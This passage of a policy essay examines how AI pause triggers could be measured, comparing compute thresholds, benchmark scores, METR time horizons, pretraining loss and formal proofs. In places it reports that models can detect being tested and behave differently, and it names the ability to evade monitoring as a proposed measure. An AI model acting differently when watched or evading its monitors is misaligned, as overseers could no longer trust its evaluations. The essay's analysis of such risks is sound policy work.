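A second method starts from the hardware. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chips, which can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Meta's ran at around 40% of that speed:

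(30.8 × 10⁶ × 3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵

The second result is about 16% higher, perhaps because the chip hours include restarts and later stages of training. Both results fall between the European threshold of 10²⁵ and the American one of 10²⁶, so the difference would not matter legally.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

When the EU drafted its AI Act, training compute was a reasonable guide to what a model could do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that 90 to 99% of that compute then went to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Using more compute meant training a larger model on more data, which reliably made it more capable.

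Compute is also expensive, so most companies would not reach a high threshold. At the speed of Meta's chips, 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip hours. A company with 29,000 chips would need 100 days and, at $2 per chip hour, would pay about $140 million. A developer has to plan such a run in advance, so it knows before training starts whether the model will cross the threshold, while it can't know the model's test scores that early.

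### The legal triggers

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers.

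The developer can contest the result by arguing, with its notification, that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. The Commission can also classify a model that is below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

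No exchange lets a trader argue that a particular 7% fall was harmless. The European trigger also starts automatically, but the developer has a right to rebut it. The developer could accept the compute figure and still dispute the classification by arguing about what the figure means, much like the argument about nickel prices.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the threshold, the duty to notify or the right to rebut. The Commission must still update the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, but the Act sets no deadline.

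California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers of these models must publish safety information before release and report critical incidents, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law has no equivalent of the European rebuttal. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

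California is considering some much stronger responses than these. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that would let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. If the state tied such powers to a compute threshold, developers would have far more reason to dispute whether a model had crossed it.

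### Who can check the number

Under the EU AI Act, developers must document their training compute and give the record to regulators on request, but regulators must keep trade secrets confidential. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California also relies on what companies disclose but gives government bodies a role in verifying it. A regulator or court with access to a company's logs could therefore verify the compute figure. Rival companies and the public can't see it, so they wouldn't know when they had grounds to complain.

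On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that some models had used considerably less.

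Outside estimates are often poor because analysts lack the numbers that the two formulas need. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a large database of AI models, estimates compute from a model's size and data, or from its hardware and training time, where these are known. Chip efficiency is seldom known, and Epoch AI's *Training compute decomposition* had estimates of it for only 22 models. The group expects its "confident" compute estimates to be right to within a factor of about three, and its weaker grades allow for errors of a factor of ten or thirty. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found no reliable figures for Anthropic's recent models.

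Without published figures, analysts have to work backwards from other clues. Vladimir Nesov, who posts such estimates on the forum LessWrong, had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He used the price of running the models to judge their size, and assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each:

6 × (650 × 10⁹) × (120 × 650 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶

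He revised these assumptions in a discussion that backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, began the day after Kaplan's post. He now thought 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each more likely:

6 × (450 × 10⁹) × (60 × 450 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵

Together, the two changes reduce the estimate to about a quarter of its original value, though neither looks drastic alone. This is partly because the number of parameters appears twice in the formula. The first estimate is well within California's definition of a frontier model, and the second is outside it.

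The estimates may also be biased upward. If a developer finds a way to get more capability from each operation, analysts who infer training compute from a model's abilities will overestimate the amount. That would explain why the public estimates were too high.

A developer has a stake in the compute figure it reports, and outsiders can't check that figure from public data as they can a stock index. Anthropic's disclosure deserves more trust than most because the company used it to argue for a lower threshold that would cover more of its models. McCandlish thought such a change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But the disclosure also makes Anthropic look efficient, and outsiders still have to guess which models it covers. Nesov thinks the company's largest models probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOPs.

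Auditors could make the reading far more accurate. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log the chip hours, chip type, user and purpose of every computing job. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to evade it. An error that small would matter only for companies close to the limit. However, their plan limits the share of computing that goes to improving AI capabilities, so somebody has to decide which research counts toward that share. Companies could contest that decision even if every chip hour were logged correctly.

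### What counts as training

Even a developer with perfect records has to decide which operations to count as training compute. Epoch AI points out that developers now use large amounts of compute after or alongside pretraining, and that regulators often leave this compute out. Some of it goes into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results, and into the reward models that score those results. Some also goes into generating synthetic data with one model to train another, and into distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

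Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model with 400 billion active parameters. It then has this model write 10 trillion tokens of text and trains a small model with 50 billion parameters on that text. Writing takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, because it doesn't involve adjusting the parameters. The small model's training compute depends on whether the count begins with training the large model, writing the text, or training the small model.

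| Operations included | Total | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| The above and writing the text | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| The above and training the large model | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

A recital in the EU AI Act counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), so the second row is the natural count under the Act. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications", but doesn't mention synthetic data. The third row includes most of what made the small model good, but it would make no sense as a general rule. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI, so almost every new model would have to count the compute used for older ones.

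The operation count also depends on the type of arithmetic. An H100 chip can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit ones, and SB 53 counts both kinds of operation equally. If two developers used the same chips for the same time, one could cross the threshold only because it chose 8-bit numbers.

Fine-tuning also makes it hard to say when the count is final. A model could be below 10²⁶ operations at its release and cross that threshold months later, after several rounds of further training. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a different company that fine-tunes the model counts as the developer of a new model once it has used more than a third of the original compute. The same guidelines accept an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ operations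 when the true figure was nearly 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the 10²⁵ threshold.

These would be real disputes over the reading, which stock markets have largely avoided, but they are the easiest problem to fix. Regulators could publish in advance which operations count and how to treat each kind, just as S&P publishes how it treats a share that has not traded yet. The AI Act already lets the Commission set methods for measuring and calculating such figures.

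### How the threshold drifts

No counting rule can stop developers from learning to do more with less. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical scale that combines many tests, so that they could compare models from different years that had never taken the same ones. Their work puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, which means that a developer can reach the same ability a year later with a sixth of the compute:

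10²⁶ ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵

Earlier research suggested a rate closer to threefold. The table shows how many operations it would take, at each rate, to match a model first trained with 10²⁶ operations.

| Years later | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At the sixfold rate, about 15 months after a model only just met California's definition, a developer could train an equally capable one with less compute than even the European threshold. The rate is uncertain because estimating efficiency requires knowing how much compute the models used. If outsiders have overestimated the compute used for recent models, they have probably underestimated the gain in efficiency.

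The old American thresholds were set in points, so they became more sensitive as the Dow rose. A fixed compute threshold instead becomes less sensitive to a given level of ability, so a dangerous model can fall below it. The Dow thresholds took about eight years to become 2.7 times as sensitive, whereas at a sixfold yearly gain a compute threshold changes by the same factor in under seven months.

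Cheaper chips cause a second drift, and this one resembles the Dow's. As large training runs become affordable, more companies cross a fixed threshold with models that are no longer remarkable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can therefore catch many harmless models while missing efficient, dangerous ones.

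Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far, such as one covering every model within a tenth of it. They expected this to catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. The idea resembles the exchanges' switch from points to percentages in 1998, but the exchanges could measure from a closing price that everybody knew. The company with the largest training run may not have published its size, so another developer might not be able to tell whether its own model was covered. The moving threshold would also not account for efficiency, since it would rise whenever somebody did a larger run.

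The efficiency problem already affects frontier developers. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run, even if it put no limits on its own research. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the regulations. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. At the sixfold rate, that tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of progress, so legislators would soon have to lower the threshold again.

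Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments and synthetic data as well as for the final run. But a company could run thousands of experiments, none of them near 10²⁶, and use what it learned to train a very capable model below the threshold. The company's total compute might then be a better guide than its largest single run.

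This also matters for proposed international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN worried that efficient training could soon let people produce dangerous models on smaller, unmonitored groups of chips. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He estimated that matching one of Anthropic's strongest models from earlier in 2026 would still take about 10²⁶ operations, even with the latest methods.

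### The case for compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends a narrower use of the number. Regulators would use compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then decide on any restrictions after testing them and assessing the risks. They would also update the threshold and combine it with other measures. Compute has advantages for this purpose because it is available before a model exists and is easy to calculate.

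A false alarm also does little harm if crossing the threshold leads only to a notification and some tests. The developer of a harmless model loses staff time worth a small fraction of the training run's cost. It has little reason to dispute whether the true figure was 0.9 or 1.1 × 10²⁵, just as few traders would sue over a 15-minute halt. But if a pause of several months let a competitor take the lead, the company could lose far more than a lawsuit would cost, and it would hold most of the evidence about how much compute it had used.

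A filter of this kind can catch too many models, but it must not miss the dangerous ones. That favours a low threshold and frequent reviews, even if they mean more paperwork for developers. SB 53 requires a state department to reconsider the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027, although at the sixfold rate a threshold would already be badly out of date by each review. The AI Act lets the Commission classify some models below the 10²⁵ threshold, but the Commission has to find those models first and then defend its judgement of each one.

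## Capability measures: public scores with disputed meaning

Unlike a compute threshold, a trigger based on what a model can do would not weaken as developers learned to train with fewer operations. But ability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure has a scale on which each extra point means the same improvement, as each extra degree on a thermometer means the same rise in temperature. A trigger does not need such a scale, because it only has to register that a model has passed one threshold. People still have to agree on what that threshold means and how to tell that a model has passed it.

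### A pause at 50% on Humanity's Last Exam

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues introduced a benchmark of academic questions from about 1,000 specialists. They kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, so early scores were bound to be low. The best on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, which let a model do things like search the web or run calculations.

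If the leading developers had agreed in January 2025 to pause training once a model scored 50%, the date of the pause would have depended on how they counted. The table shows what appears to be the first qualifying score under each version of the rule, based on the developers' own announcements.

| What counts | First score of 50% or more | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Questions without images, tools allowed | Grok 4 Heavy, 50.7% | July 2025 |
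| All questions, tools allowed | GPT-5.2 Pro, 50.0% | December 2025 |
| All questions, no tools | Claude Mythos Preview, 56.8% | April 2026 |

xAI's Grok 4 Heavy scored only 44.4% on the full set. OpenAI could have argued that 50.0% was a rounded figure, or that a second run might have fallen just short. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so a rule covering only models on general sale would have been triggered later still.

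There are reasonable arguments for testing models both with and without tools. People who use a model let it search the web, so a score with tools better reflects what it can do. But a search may also turn up the published questions and their answers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.1% with tools in February 2026 and 40.0% without.

The answer key has errors too. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated that published research contradicted 29% of the chemistry and biology answers. The benchmark's makers later had experts review a similar group of questions, and put the figure at about 18%. If 15% of all the answers were wrong, a model that got 56% of the sound questions right would score only:

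0.85 × 56% ≈ 48%

A developer hoping to avoid the pause would have no reason to correct such errors, and its critics could say the model had really passed.

The makers also cut the test from 3,000 questions to 2,500 within months, and have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the Diamond set in October 2026. An agreement based on Humanity's Last Exam would have to name the version that counts, just as a hurricane bond has to name the version of the storm record it relies on.

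Finally, all the scores in the table came from the developers, who choose how long a model may work on each question. Outside testers can examine only the models they can access. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2 on the company's general capability measure. A trigger based only on public models would not cover these.

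Careful drafting could settle most of these points in advance. By November 2026 hardly anyone could have denied that models had passed 50%, so the dispute would have been about when they passed it. But the three versions of the rule would have triggered on dates spanning nine months, and developers released several generations of models in that time.

It is also unclear why a pause should begin at 50% on an academic exam. A high score does not show that a model can do a researcher's job, let alone that it is dangerous. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that led Epoch AI's capability ranking, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

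That ranking, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks so that no single answer key matters much, and its scores come with error ranges. Epoch AI put GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.2 in February 2026, with a range from 153.7 to 159.7. If the threshold had been 157, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had reached it. Anthropic's internal version of the index gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 149. Epoch AI's public version gives it 147.1, with an upper limit of 148.5, so the two versions differ by more than the stated margin.

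### Task length and its wide margins

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can finish. It has skilled people do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. According to the blog emptysqua.re, the duration of a task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. If one person needs an hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

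chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon would therefore not finish four-hour tasks reliably. With a k of 0.6, it would finish about 70% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 30% of 16-hour tasks.

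GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and o3, in 2025, had one of nearly two hours. In February 2026 METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The top of that range is about four doublings above the bottom. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months, so the range covers about 16 months of progress. A trigger set at 40 hours might already have fired, or might have been six months away.

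The range is so wide because the best models can do nearly every task in the test. In January, METR (2026) noted that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post from April 2026, had predicted that the intervals would be too wide to show whether that spring's new model was better than Opus 4.6.

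The human times are uncertain as well. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the assumptions, but the horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times, as large as the ordinary difference between people, could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 is nearly five months of progress. METR's measure is therefore better at showing how fast AI is improving than at showing whether a model has passed a given threshold.

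Equal percentage increases in time horizon also don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

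In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe these abilities as "getting harder to measure". In one task, models designed tests of AI for METR's staff to score, and the staff found none of the tests useful. Such tasks are closer to the research that people worry about AI automating, but a score based on staff judgement is easier to dispute than one a computer can check.

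A capability score might also be unavailable when a trigger needs one. S&P publishes its index every second, but METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may take some time to measure a new model and may skip some releases.

### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that involves no exam. A model's pretraining loss shows how badly it predicts text it has not seen, before any later training. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

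loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a language model gave the first token a probability of 50% and the second 25%, its loss on the two would be (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 ≈ 1.04. A lower loss is better; 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% for the right token, and 0.70 to about 50%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it expresses the same quantity on another scale.

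OpenAI published this figure for 13 models, measured on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A fall of 0.02 takes eleven months at the first rate and less than seven weeks at the second. A small measurement error could therefore have shifted the date of a trigger far more in the earlier years than it could now.

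Pachocki expects new and transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. That makes the threshold hard to justify. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss.

Losses from different companies are not directly comparable because the companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to 90 for each. If one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens, its model's loss is 0.90. If the other's splits it into 130, its model's loss is 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's range. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per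 word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. OpenAI staff answered that this is easy to correct. It is if everyone uses the same text and divides the total by something like the number of characters, but the companies have not yet agreed on either.

People have also disagreed about what the 2026 acceleration means. Mowshowitz notes a worry that the chart does not correct for OpenAI's own change of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the figures but suggests that, instead of AI speeding up its own development, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. General capability indexes show no such break, and METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår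 förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. A trigger that ignored causes, as a circuit breaker does, could act before these questions were settled.

More seriously, loss misses everything a model learns later, through reinforcement learning. The table combines figures from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), which took them from Kaplan's post of 4 December. Kaplan also disclosed in that post how little compute most Claude models had needed. The scores are from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

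| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss, although o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3. Loss can therefore suggest a model's minimum capability, but not its maximum.

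### How a developer could move the reading

Companies now want high scores because high scores attract customers. If a high score triggered a pause, companies would want low scores, and outsiders would have to watch for weak testing as well as inflated results.

The simplest way to raise a score is to train on the test. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions and can work out 45% of the rest:

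10% + 0.9 × 45% ≈ 50.5%

A model trained on a benchmark's questions can pass a 50% threshold that it would otherwise have missed. This training can happen by accident, since benchmark questions spread across the internet and end up in training data.

A tester can lower a model's score simply by putting in less effort, for example by allowing fewer attempts. If a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, it will solve it at least once in four attempts about 76% of the time. Two testers who allow one and four attempts will therefore report very different scores, though neither has made a mistake. Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so a result may not show what they would do in ordinary use.

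Loss can be manipulated too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. An auditor would spot that trick, but a company might also change its training method for good reasons that happen to worsen the loss, and it could be unclear whether that was cheating.

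If testers publish their questions, developers can train on them, but if they keep the questions secret, nobody else can check the score. An independent auditor who holds a secret test is probably the best compromise, but people then have to trust the auditor, whereas anyone with share prices can recalculate the S&P 500.

### Capability thresholds in company policies

AI companies have already set capability triggers for themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the companies' safety frameworks name dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. The companies then test their models for these abilities. In one kind of test, novices attempt steps of a simulated task, some with a model and some without, and the tester compares how many in each group succeed.

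The results of such trials are rarely clear. If 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 16 of 50 succeed with it, the model seems to raise the success rate by 12 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +29 points, so the data fit either no effect or a large one.

In May 2025, Anthropic tightened security and added safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's weapons threshold, though it had not confirmed this. This cautious choice worked because the added measures were not too burdensome. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the evidence on whether the model could replace a junior researcher included a survey of 16 employees. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the process was "breaking down".

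Later that month Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Kaplan told *Time* magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors continued. The company also argued that it could not show from its tests whether the risks were low or high. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and safety goals.

Among the critics, Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety cited the decision among its reasons for calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It had over 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the organisers' newsletter. The argument about competitors has some force, since a firm that pauses alone mostly gives up its lead. But it would have had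 the same force in 2023, when the company first made the commitment. A company that writes a trigger binding only itself can drop it whenever it wants.

Risk reports replace a threshold with a judgement that outsiders have trouble checking. In October 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic report and agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low as of July. METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR noted that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had also relied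 substantially on non-public evidence.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose to measure

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and to stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. He acknowledges that loss is hard to compare between companies, doesn't correspond to any particular danger, and doesn't account for later training, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

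Kaplan welcomed the idea but thought loss alone would make a poor limit. He argued that it would miss reinforcement learning and encourage companies to rely on it more. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his concern that reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

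Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss:

- the model's overall ability after all its training, using a number such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
- its ability to evade the systems that monitor it
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

Lorica (2026) also thinks, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, that AI's share of the research and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance. More measures would make a dangerous model harder to miss. They would also give a company more readings to contest, unless the agreement said whether one breach was enough to trigger the breaker.

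The third measure is closest to what people fear, which is AI improving itself faster than humans can supervise, but it is also the hardest to verify. METR's evaluators had unusually deep access for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Newsroom America summarises their finding as a possible doubling of the pace of progress. Outsiders can't recalculate that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and even the evaluators, who saw all of it, were unsure of the figure.

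Anthropic hopes that auditors will fill the gap. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company will give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff. The terms of these evaluations will matter. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR (2026) approved the final text. The American exchanges that run the circuit breaker have no such control over what S&P publishes.

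### Other pause triggers and their critics

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI developers signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that after training a model that advances the frontier, a developer wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. The days would be easy to count, but the parties would still have to agree on when training had finished and which models advanced the frontier.

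Dean and Larsen propose a cap on computing for capabilities research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. The cap would apply all the time, so no score would have to trigger it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, define the work such a cap would cover, and want reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to apply the definition. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that should count. That would make the cap harder to evade, but would give companies more reason to complain.

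Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States should pause soon and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers a pause a mistake if it means resuming later in a worse position. He is more open to adjusting the speed of development, but says nobody has worked out what this would mean in practice, and that unless someone does, politicians may rush to adopt a flawed version.

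Any limit on the models themselves also faces the objection that researchers would keep finding better methods during a pause and could use them all at once when it ended. A thief, or a rival that ignored the limit, could use them sooner. Larsen, Lifland and Westover accept this, but think a loss limit would still be worth having if a reasonable third party enforced it. The delay does net harm only if the later surge outweighs the time gained, and companies could tighten the rule as they learned how others evaded it. The three would prefer a version that also restricts research into better training methods.

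Ending a pause would probably cause more argument than starting one. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. Somebody would have to judge whether a new method was good enough, while companies lost money each week. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. American exchanges avoid this problem by starting to reopen shares after a fixed 15 minutes, without having to show that the danger has passed. Developers could also fix the length of a training pause, but they might then have to resume before solving the safety problem.

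## AI events anyone can check: formal proofs, broken codes and damage

A benchmark score means little unless outsiders trust whoever ran the test. But if an AI system writes a formal proof of a famous theorem or finds the factors of a huge number, anyone with a suitable computer can check the result without trusting the tester.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A formal proof is one that a computer has checked down to the basic rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

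A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 shows how this works. Lean builds whole numbers from 0 and an operation S, meaning "the next number", so 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). The proof applies them one at a time:

2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from a rule. Persuasive writing or a good reputation can't get a false claim such as 2 + 2 = 5 accepted. An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", as *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) demonstrates with the theorem 2 = 2, but Lean tracks these gaps and anyone can search for them.

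Human referees can't be as certain about a long proof. When Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, the referees worked on it for years and said they were only 99% certain. Turning it into a formal proof then took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, so people setting a trigger could now require a formal proof without having to wait years for one.

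### Wrong statements and faulty checkers

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people have to check that the code states the theorem they mean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a Lean version that fails to exclude zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the kernel would reject any attempt to prove it. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the code covered only exponents divisible by four, a case Fermat proved himself, Lean would accept a correct proof that left out all the other exponents.

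The same post looks at the papers OpenAI released in October 2026. About 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code did, but a reader could easily assume so.

Lean's kernel can also have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, a checker that another programmer wrote separately. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof relied on two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Lean's developers received a report of the kernel bug on 28 July and had a fix an hour later.

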